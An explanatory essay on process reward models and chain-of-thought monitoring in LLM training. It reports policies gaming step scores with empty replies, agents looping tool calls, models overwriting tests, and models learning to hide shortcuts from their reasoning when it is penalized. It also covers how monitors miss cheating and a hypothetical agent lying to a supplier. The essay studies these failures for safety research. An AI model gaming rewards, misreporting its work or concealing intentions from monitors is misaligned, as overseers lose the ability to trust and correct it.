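In one nine-step solution from Cheng and colleagues' training runs, the first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The PRM reasonably gave the planning steps high scores and the faulty calculations low ones. But training summed the scores, so the update made planning more likely and calculating less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving the problems.

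The minimum rule led to a different hack. The policy learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A PRM of this type scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows, and "Thank you." contains no mathematical error. If "Thank you." scores 0.99, it beats a real ten-step solution with 0.95 on every step, which scores 0.95 under the minimum rule and about 0.60 under the product rule.

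Policies can also exploit the way a solution divides into steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same collapse into empty or nonsensical replies with a PRM trained on human labels. With labels from another model, the empty replies disappeared, but the policy began to write its entire solution as one step, leaving the PRM only one item to grade. In the *VeriGate* experiments, by contrast, wrong solutions with high PRM scores had more words and more steps than wrong solutions with low scores, even though the reward was the product of the step scores, which penalizes length. An extra step barely lowers the product if the PRM scores it close to 1.

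### High scores with almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how far a PRM's scores can drift from accuracy. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 competition problems, with PRM scores as the only reward. They ran the training once with each of two open PRMs and separately tracked the share of correct answers.

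| PRM | How it scores a solution | Reward reached | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | estimated chance of success after the last step | above 0.8 | peaked at 3–4% | elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen, 7B | lowest step score, where a low score signals an error | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% | "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." |

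The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this merges two runs that failed in quite different ways. The Skywork PRM rewards signs that a solution is heading toward success, and the policy learned to produce those signs. The Qwen PRM penalizes mistakes, and the safest way to avoid them is to make no mathematical claims.

To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded with the mathematics unchanged. Training had raised the model's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395, and rewording cut it to 0.472. The lost 0.169 is 43% of the gain, and they attribute it to style. The other 57% survived rewording, but it can't have been much of an improvement in reasoning either, because nearly all the answers were still wrong. They also didn't reword the untrained model's solutions as a control,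 so the test doesn't show how much of the drop comes from rewording alone.

The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size. In the VeriGate experiments, the same model scored between 0% and 3.3% on AIME 2024 after training on checked answers, so Tiwari and colleagues' policy had little chance of earning its reward by solving the problems. A stronger policy might have hacked the reward less, or later. The experiment does show that these PRMs gave near-perfect scores to worthless text.

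Ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness to style. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing solutions, both the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork PRM usually changed their scores by less than 0.1. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. The paper is inconsistent about solutions paired with the wrong question. According to the text, Skywork catches the mismatch and Qwen mostly misses it, but in the table of averages Qwen's score drops more.

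### A video editor that doesn't finish

Agents that use tools can run into the same problem. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising through training while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) studied such a case in detail in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* and found a partial fix.

They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers. Its tasks ranged from picking shots to the "fine cut", which adds sound and transitions and took the untrained model 87 turns on average. One language model scored each turn, and the finished work got its own score, from a program, a different language model or both. Each turn's update used

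A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

where A_outcome compares the finished result with other attempts at the same task, and A_process compares the turn with the same-numbered turn in those attempts. In one run λ stayed at 0.5. In another they lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

| Training | Overall score | Fine cut | Attempts cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
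| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| λ fixed at 0.5 | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| λ lowered to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With λ fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 under outcome-only training, and often used up its budget before submitting any result. A judge that sees one turn at a time will tend to approve another check of the footage, because checking once more is usually sensible.

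Process rewards helped most on the fine cut, probably because those attempts mix good and bad turns, which a single reward for the whole attempt can't separate. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's fine-cut turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 55% and 9% for picking shots. On the three shorter tasks, lowering λ to zero did about as well as never using process rewards (0.568 against 0.559).

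There are two reasons to be cautious about this fix. Zhao and colleagues chose the window for lowering λ after seeing where the outcome reward began to fall, so someone applying the method to a new task would need a trustworthy outcome measure to choose the window. The largest gain in the table is also in the fine-cut score, which is itself a proxy because it comes entirely from a language model's judgment.

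### Letting the outcome decide

Lowering λ works around a weakness of any fixed mix of the two rewards. Take the formula from the previous section:

R = λ · R_process + (1 − λ) · R_outcome

Suppose the policy's honest attempts at a problem are correct 10% of the time and get an average PRM score of 0.8, while an empty reply is never correct but gets a PRM score of 1.0. With λ = 0.5, honest attempts earn an average of 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 and the empty reply earns 0.50, so training favors the empty reply. With λ = 0.2, honest attempts earn 0.24 and the empty reply earns 0.20. The break-even point is λ = 1/3, but it drops to about 0.05 if the policy solves the problem only 1% of the time. A weight that is safe on moderately hard problems can therefore be exploited on the hardest ones, where guidance on the steps would be most useful.

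Giving the process reward only to right answers removes this trade-off. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a wrong answer 0, whatever the quality of its reasoning, and a right answer 1 + λ · R_process. An empty reply then scores 0, and good reasoning only affects the ranking among right answers. The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. With eight attempts and a 5% chance of success per attempt, that happens about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

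VeriGate reverses the gate. It bases rewards only on the checked answers when some attempts at a problem are right and others wrong, and uses the PRM's scores when all attempts fail. The figures below are simple averages over the paper's six benchmarks.

| Policy | PRM scores only | Checked answers only | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.0% | 24.8% | 27.8% |
| 7B | 40.9% | 42.0% | 43.6% |

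The gate clearly protected the smaller model but had only a modest advantage over plain outcome training. A refined version of outcome training reached 26.6% with the same model.

VeriGate also uses the PRM on the problems where it is least reliable. The paper's plots show that PRM scores match correctness well on easier problems but poorly on hard ones. The method partly compensates by comparing the attempts with each other. If a stock phrase adds 0.1 to every score in the group, the average also rises by 0.1 and the bonus cancels. But if only some attempts use the phrase, the bonus doesn't cancel, and the policy would learn to use the phrase.

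### Retraining the scorer and grading whole proofs

A PRM goes out of date as the policy trains because the policy starts producing text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. The obvious response is to keep training the PRM too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, which does this without new human labels by deriving step scores from outcome labels as training proceeds.

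Proof problems often have no final answer to check. After giving up on PRMs for R1, DeepSeek later took another approach. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a whole proof, list its faults and grade it: 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. Human experts supplied the first grades. This counts as supervising the process because any step can lower the grade, though the policy still gets one number for the whole proof.

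A grader rewarded only for matching the experts' grade can exploit that reward by giving a flawed proof the correct score of 0 and inventing faults to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. When they added this check to the reward, the second model's own quality rating of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

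The policy has to write a proof and then grade its own work. Leaving out a formatting condition, its reward is

R = 0.76 · (grade of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment)

A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the policy correctly explains what is wrong with it, and 0 if the policy calls it perfect. The 0.24 rewards honesty, but in principle it also allows a hack. A policy that can't find its own mistakes and always calls its proofs perfect earns 0.10 on average if it succeeds 10% of the time. It could earn 0.24 every time by planting an obvious error and pointing it out. If the proof and the self-assessment had equal weight, such a policy would earn more by planting errors on any problem with a success rate below 50%. A policy that is good at finding its mistakes has no reason to do this, since it gets the 0.24 whenever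 an honest attempt fails.

As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to grade, and these proofs became new training data for the grader. The grader analyzed each proof many times, the second model confirmed or rejected the faults it found, and the lowest confirmed grade became the label. In the last two rounds, these labels completely replaced human ones. The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grader. Producing the proofs took a lot of computation, with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each.

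A weak grader gives much less protection. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to set the reward for grade-school problems. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, because the policy had learned to produce piles of brackets and made-up HTML tags that the judge scored highly.

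### When a rule can check every step

Formal proof checking uses no learned judgment. Lean, the proof language used in VeriLogic, checks proofs mechanically with a small program that *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) calls a trusted kernel. A proof about all odd numbers must work for an arbitrary odd number. The four examples in the student's Reply A prove four separate facts, so the kernel would reject them as a proof of the general claim. Reply B would pass once written out in Lean. As with any outcome reward, the policy gets a single pass or fail at the end, but it can pass only if every inference is valid.

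The guarantee covers only the statement in Lean. If a model mistranslates the question, a valid proof of the wrong claim earns full reward. The kernel also doesn't restrict the method of proof, so it would accept the search for six consecutive primes that Ren and colleagues counted as a shortcut.

Code can have the same guarantee if someone writes a formal specification and the model proves that its program meets it. Most coding rewards come from tests, which are closer to Reply A's four examples. A gate based on the outcome is only as reliable as the check it uses. According to *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models trained on test-based rewards have overwritten the tests, altered the scoring functions and ended programs early to get a pass.

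The *Lean4AgenticRL* project tries to extend formal checking to software agents in general. A language model translates the agent's plan into stages, each with conditions that must hold when it ends, such as having reproduced a bug. Programs check some conditions and a language model judges the rest. Each stage's score starts at +1 if the whole attempt succeeds or −1 if it fails, then goes up or down by 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. The worst stage of a successful attempt therefore scores 0.5, well above the −0.8 for the best stage of a failed one.

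The agent still found hacks that satisfied the judge, such as printing fixed text or rerunning the same command. The researchers added fixed rules to penalize these habits, which raised the share of software problems solved from 49.4% to 56.0% in a short training run. Such rules cover only hacks that someone has already noticed.

Lean does much less here than in mathematics. It combines the judgments about a stage correctly but can't check whether they are true. Language models translate the plan, decide which actions belong to which stage and judge the conditions that programs can't check. In an audit of 1,200 attempts, a stronger model found errors in 8.0% of the translated conditions, 6.2% of the assignments of actions to stages and 4.8% of the stage rewards. The trained agents still improved on their benchmarks, so error rates like these don't rule out useful training.

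Many tasks have neither rules for the steps nor a reliable check on the result. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* studies one such task, training a model to say which of two replies is better and why. Guessing gives the correct verdict half the time, so requiring a correct verdict still lets through a lot of bad reasoning. In one example, the model correctly prefers the first of two answers about the French Revolution but calls both factually correct, missing the errors in the second. Among the leading models tested, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, but such mismatches were rare on mathematics problems.

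That paper's remedy was to score critiques by their overlap with human-written ones. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time unaided and 92% of the time when it could compare the main points with a human critique. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained another model to predict the score for examples without one, and kept retraining it as the policy changed. The process reward for most of the data was therefore a learned estimate again.

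## What happens to visible reasoning when it is rewarded or penalized

DeepSeek's safety reward model read R1's chain of thought along with its answer, so R1 could lose reward for what it wrote while thinking. Many safety researchers want developers to avoid this, because a chain of thought is one of the few places where a person or a monitoring model can see what a system is about to do and why. Process supervision grades this same text in order to improve it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that reading the chain of thought for signs of intended misbehavior is promising, though some misbehavior will slip through. They warned that the chain of thought's usefulness for monitoring may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

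### Why a penalty can silence a behavior without stopping it

Suppose a coding model can attempt a problem honestly, which works half the time, or take a shortcut that always passes the tests. When the model takes the shortcut, its reasoning usually mentions it. The developers subtract 0.6 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Ψ is again the reward minus the average, and the numbers are invented.

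| | Share of attempts | Reward before | Ψ before | Reward with penalty | Ψ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 50% | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | +0.02 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 45% | 1.0 | +0.25 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 5% | 1.0 | +0.25 | 1.0 | +0.52 |

The penalty makes the mentioned shortcut less likely, as intended. But it also lowers the average reward, so training now reinforces the unmentioned shortcut twice as strongly as before. Shortcuts as a whole may become rarer for a while, because the unmentioned kind starts at only 5%. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, since the unmentioned shortcut still earns 1.0 and honest work still earns 0.5. Only a check that catches the shortcut in the code would change that.

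The penalty could work if the model had to write about the shortcut in order to take it. That may be true for long, complicated plans, but Yu and colleagues' small model often solved its puzzles without needing its written reasoning.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

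Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a longer account from Google's safety report on the model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from about 89 to 80. So the model still disclosed most of its shortcuts, but probably in fewer or milder words. Anyone tracking the run by counting those terms would have seen a large improvement while shortcuts were increasing.

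In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, since policies often hack more as training goes on, with or without a penalty. The run was also small and not part of any production model. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

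### Developers' policies and their accidents

OpenAI has a similar policy, based on its own earlier experiments. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that rewarding reasoning for looking well behaved could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves, and reports that the company had already shown this can happen. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI as evidence that access to the reasoning often makes monitoring much more effective, but that training pressure can reshape the reasoning.

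The policy has been difficult to follow. Using a new automated system, OpenAI discovered that graders had received the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several mini models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear decline in monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify what a model is doing, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

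Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined that evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had shown that seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the graders' scores, and that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score. The reviewer judged that these results removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident.

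The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those and lost reward only when it did. The penalty would then affect 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Neither of OpenAI's tests would detect this, yet training on this scale might include enough such attempts to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but there would be less evidence that the model had a bad goal in the first place.

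OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, didn't change much. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties but suspects that others change at different speeds. The reviewer would also like tests of whether a model stops admitting to rare bad tendencies.

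Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to the same review, graders could see the chain of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research noted in an earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it had not been a top priority. Redwood also praised OpenAI, prematurely, for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure.

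The three companies treat these cases as mistakes or warnings, whereas DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning on purpose. The three companies' policies cover only grading of the chain of thought, so a developer can follow them and still change it by training on other things.

### Whether scoring correct steps carries the same risk

Rewarding correct steps looks safer than penalizing stated intentions. The step labels are about the mathematics, and a model that calculates wrongly usually gets the wrong answer whether or not it writes the calculation down, so it gains little by leaving the calculation out.

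Doubtful steps are different because penalizing them can teach the policy to hide the doubt. Suppose the student's Reply A had included the line "I can't prove this, but four cases fit, so I'll assume it." A grader would probably mark that step down. The policy could raise its score by finding a proof, but it would be much easier to delete the admission and write "therefore". That would make the solution no sounder, and the reader would lose its most useful sentence. Correctness scores carry the same kind of risk wherever admitting a weakness lowers the score more than hiding it does.

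It is still unclear how much this matters in practice. Google's run tested a penalty on shortcuts, so it provides little evidence about labels for correct algebra. The risk should be smallest where a program can check the step, because a confident tone doesn't raise the score there, and largest with a learned PRM that responds to style. The risk also grows if labelers mark down steps they consider improper as well as steps that are false, because the score then depends on stated intentions again.

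One way to reduce the conflict is to grade only the solution the model gives the user, not the reasoning that came before it. This suits mathematical proofs because the reader needs every step anyway. But Redwood Research points to cases where training on a model's outputs also changed its chain of thought, and considers this plausibly a bigger threat to monitorability than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Later models may also inherit uninformative reasoning if developers train them on earlier models' text.

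### Other parts of training that change the reasoning

Even a reward that ignores the content of the reasoning can make it less informative. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to keep its chains of thought short, using a length penalty that depended on getting the answer right. They then had another model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for whether it was understandable and contained everything needed to reach the output. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the average rating fell slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48, after 200 training steps.

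The KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, may also do harm. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway. The reasoning matched what the model did in a run without the KL penalty, but not in a run with it. One possible explanation is that the starting model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text in the reasoning, while the reward for cheating outweighed the penalty on the code. This comparison involved only two runs, so it needs follow-up.

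The broadest evidence comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues. They used two indirect measures: how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. High scores on either suggest that the model's written reasoning may reveal less.

| Part of development | Effect found |
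|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity (the model predicts text better) | more ability without written reasoning |
| Some changes to the network's architecture | more ability without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | can increase control over the reasoning |
| Training on text written by models | can increase control over the reasoning |

The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. In the pseudonymous post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and how well models perform without written reasoning.

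The result on reinforcement learning complicates an earlier, more hopeful one from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but the ability fell quickly with more training after pretraining. Both findings can be true, since kinds of reinforcement learning differ, but they make it unsafe to assume that further training will keep control low. Control also varies between developers. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

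These trends make penalties on reasoning riskier. In the table of shortcuts, silent shortcuts started at 5% of attempts. A model that can do more without writing anything would start with a larger share, so training would have more silent behavior to reinforce. Leaving the reasoning ungraded avoids the pressure from penalties, but it doesn't stop the decline that comes from better pretraining.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

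Some researchers accept a limited amount of training on reasoning. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, published by FAR.AI, describes a two-stage approach in which the model first imitates examples that include reasoning, then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards only its actions. Imitation puts some pressure on the reasoning, but the second stage never rewards the model for reasoning that fools a grader.

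Anwar and colleagues go further and reward the reasoning directly, for how much it reveals about the output. They don't use a monitor or labels of good and bad behavior. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for pair i is

r_i = (1 / length of o_i) · [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( average of π(o_i | x, z_k) over all n chains ) ]

Suppose n is 4 and the first output is a program that cheats its tests. The model gives that program a probability of 0.8 after the chain of thought that produced it, which describes the cheat, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three chains of thought. The average is 0.3, so the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the first chain of thought were so vague that the program was equally likely after all four, the reward would be log 1 = 0. Mentioning a shortcut therefore earns reward here, whereas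 Google's accidental penalty discouraged it.

A model could also earn this reward by giving ordinary phrases a private meaning. To discourage that, the method penalizes the model if a given chain of thought leads to different outputs than it did before this training. It also focuses on the least informative three quarters of the chains, so the model can't raise its average just by improving reasoning that was already clear.

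On the model with shortened reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 24% on AIME. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the loss is too strong for MMLU-Pro and AIME.

A harder test used a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating before the new training and 37.4% after, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised the share caught to 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. Without the penalty on private meanings, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms reached 20.1% and the model produced far fewer honest solutions. Even with the best version of the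 training, the monitor missed more than three fifths of the cheating, so the training only partly repaired the damage, and it would have been better to avoid that damage in the first place.

The method also helped monitors predict unsafe behavior in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add that reasoning and output became more consistent across settings. Part of the improvement can come from changed behavior, because the model may start doing something its reasoning describes better instead of revealing what it was already doing.

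Being informative about the output is still different from being informative about what a monitor needs to know. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which develops an earlier version of the method, splits the information like this:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The left side is the information the reasoning Z gives about the output O, beyond what the prompt X already gives. Y is the property the monitor is checking for, such as whether the program cheats. Training raises the total, but could do so entirely through the last term, which covers every other detail of the output. The paper argues that the first term can't fall if training only adds information about the output, but grants that this isn't guaranteed. In its experiments, monitors did generally become more accurate as the total rose. In the extreme, though, the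 reward could lead the model to copy its output into its reasoning, which would tell a monitor that can already read the program nothing new.

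## The safety argument for supervising process

Policies learn to game step scores, and grading a model's reasoning can teach it to hide things. Both problems make it worth going back to why people expected process supervision to make AI safer in the first place. Writing for Ought in 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the best-known version of the argument. It has three premises:

1. For many long-range tasks, nobody can collect the outcome data that training would need.
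2. Where people can measure outcomes, a capable enough system will eventually game the measure.
3. A system built from small tasks that people understand can do without outcome data, so it avoids both problems.

### Why Ought wanted to do without outcomes

When a model forecasts a vaccine's effects thirty years ahead, its trainers have to wait thirty years to check the forecast against the outcome. Feedback is also slow in AI policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research. It comes much faster for keeping people watching videos, persuading them in a short conversation or designing toxic molecules, so AI will tend to get good at those tasks first. In an earlier talk, Stuhlmüller gave more everyday examples of questions without a clear metric, such as whether to have a particular medical procedure.

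The worry about gaming is Goodhart's law applied to very capable systems. Nobody can write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on substitutes that can't fully separate what seems good from what is good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a strong enough optimizer will eventually corrupt an institution or tamper with a sensor if that is the easiest way to raise the score.

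Their alternative is to trust a system because of how its parts fit together. Archaeologists can't check the age of the first stone tools against a known answer. They infer it from the age of the surrounding sediment, which they estimate from the magnetic record in its minerals. Astronomers likewise expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. The telescope is a slightly awkward example, though, because engineers had spent years testing those modules. Much of what people know about good processes comes from observing earlier outcomes.

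### The iron-supplement review

Ought's main example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest starting like this:

1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, what benefit, and what evidence would settle the decision.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question in people similar to the user, whether it is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
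4. Throw out every study that fails any of these tests.
5. Summarize the evidence from the studies that remain.
6. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Each of these is short enough for a person to demonstrate or grade. Someone can read a paper's methods section and check whether the model was right to call the study a randomized trial, without learning whether the iron helped. Developers can therefore train each part on human examples and feedback for that part alone. Ought was building its research assistant, Elicit, this way, connecting language-model tasks such as search, summarization and classification. About 1,500 people used Elicit each month in early 2022.

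Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this is far from a great process. If trials that found no benefit from iron mostly went unpublished, a system could carry out all six steps perfectly and still give too favorable an answer. Checking the steps one by one wouldn't reveal the problem, because the fault is a missing step. Someone would have to know about publication bias and add a step to account for it.

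### Whether the work divides into parts

Process supervision depends on dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, an approach known as factored cognition. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this the fundamental problem to solve. The system can do some of the dividing, since choosing subtasks is another subtask, but someone still has to judge whether it chose well.

That is easiest where people already agree on how to do the work, as they largely do for reviews of medical trials. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) notes that some alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Other parts are conceptual, and people evaluate them mainly by thinking about them, which is a comparatively weak check. So the tasks with the least outcome data may also be the ones where people know least about what a good process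 looks like. Ought's first premise is sound, but its being true makes the third harder to satisfy.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) doubted that understandable parts make a large system easier to understand. The commenter expected to predict the failures of a model optimized for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome more carefully. The objection has some force, since large programs are hard to debug. But it assumes the environment stays the same, and another commenter pointed out that a system optimized only for a measured result may misbehave once conditions change.

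### Whether the parts keep their meaning

Labeling the parts of a system doesn't make them work as labeled. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero has a network that appears to model how the game changes after each move, but training adjusted all its networks together to produce high rewards and be consistent with each other. That network therefore only has to be useful to the others, and needn't describe the game in a way a person could follow.

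Language models can drift in the same way. In a process-based question-answering system, one part might learn from people how to write search queries, while other parts extract passages and summarize them. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web, kept much of this structure but learned whichever search strategies led to highly rated final answers. A system trained this way may write queries that a careful researcher would not. Stuhlmüller and Byun place WebGPT between process-based and outcome-based systems.

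Modern reasoning models divide problems into written steps as they go, which looks like what Ought wanted, but training on checked answers rewards whatever steps lead to the right result. Consistent with this, the answers of Yu and colleagues' small model often came to depend less on its written reasoning as training went on.

### The pull toward end-to-end training

In Ought's essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun call outcome-based training an attractor, a state that systems tend to move toward and stay in. A team can start by dividing the work sensibly among a system's parts, but sooner or later someone notices that tuning all the parts together improves the metric.

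They hoped that process-based systems could be an attractor as well, though they conceded that this pull looks much narrower than the opposite one. One part of the system might propose changing some weights because the change improves overall results. Another part would examine the reasoning behind the proposal, find that the change would blur the components' roles, and reject it. This pull works only within a single system, and it needs a fairly sharp distinction between components with clear roles and those without.

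Vendrov replied that such an evaluator would work, but that the people running the system would have no reason to install one and would face strong pressure to optimize for the final metric. Vendrov thought economics offered a better route. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, or it could connect a general vision network to a general movement network. The second option may well be cheaper, because many companies can share the cost of training the general networks.

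Sharing parts is a weak safeguard, even if it is easy, because the shared parts can be trained on outcomes. Vendrov raised a similar doubt about fine-tuned language models, asking whether they have the safety profile of process-based or outcome-based systems.

### How the 2022 predictions turned out

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought process-based systems were ahead in 2022, because most software used little machine learning and used it for small, well-defined jobs. A commenter on Ought's summary of its plans objected that the comparison should include human brains, which seem mostly outcome-based and fairly inscrutable, in which case process-based systems were never clearly ahead.

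They were right about the pressure toward end-to-end training. They also thought impressive results from process feedback might change researchers' tastes, but this mostly didn't happen, at least in public. Lightman and colleagues published such a result in 2023, using step labels. DeepSeek still gave up on step scores for R1, and other leading developers have published too little to show whether they did the same.

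Ought also expected that trouble with early advanced systems would show the advantages of process supervision, and that people would then switch to it for the most important uses. Models have since gamed outcome measures, for example by overwriting the tests that grade their code. But models have also gamed learned scores for individual reasoning steps, which is one reason DeepSeek gave those scores up. The strongest support for Ought's essay comes from proofs that have no final answer to check, for which DeepSeek later trained a model to grade the whole argument.

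### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote about process-based supervision in August 2022, citing Ought but crediting the idea mainly to Christiano. His version differs enough from Ought's that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes needed a 7,000-word comment thread to understand it (*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, 2023).

In this version, an agent thinks for up to a set time about what to do next, takes that step, and repeats. Occasionally people stop the agent before it acts and have it generate several alternative next steps. They examine its reasoning, rate the alternatives by how good they seem, and train the agent on those ratings without carrying out any of the alternatives. The update affects only the thinking since the previous step. If people audit 1% of steps this way, a project with 2,000 steps gets about 20 audits.

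Ought wants to limit the computation that people can't inspect, but Karnofsky's version has no such limit. The agent might brainstorm for five hours in a form nobody can read, then propose an email. Karnofsky's version requires that training never use what happens after the agent sends it.

Suppose an agent negotiating with a supplier could either ask politely for a discount or invent a cheaper rival offer. If the lie works better, an outcome reward reinforces it unless someone notices. Under Karnofsky's scheme, an auditor reads both drafts before either is sent. The auditor may still believe the lie and rate it highly, but the agent gets no extra reward for fooling the supplier.

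Byrnes initially found the name misleading, because each proposed step is the outcome of hidden thinking. Karnofsky, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, answered that the length of a step matters but is a separate issue. He distinguishes training on whether something was achieved from training on whether a step seems like a well-reasoned way to achieve it.

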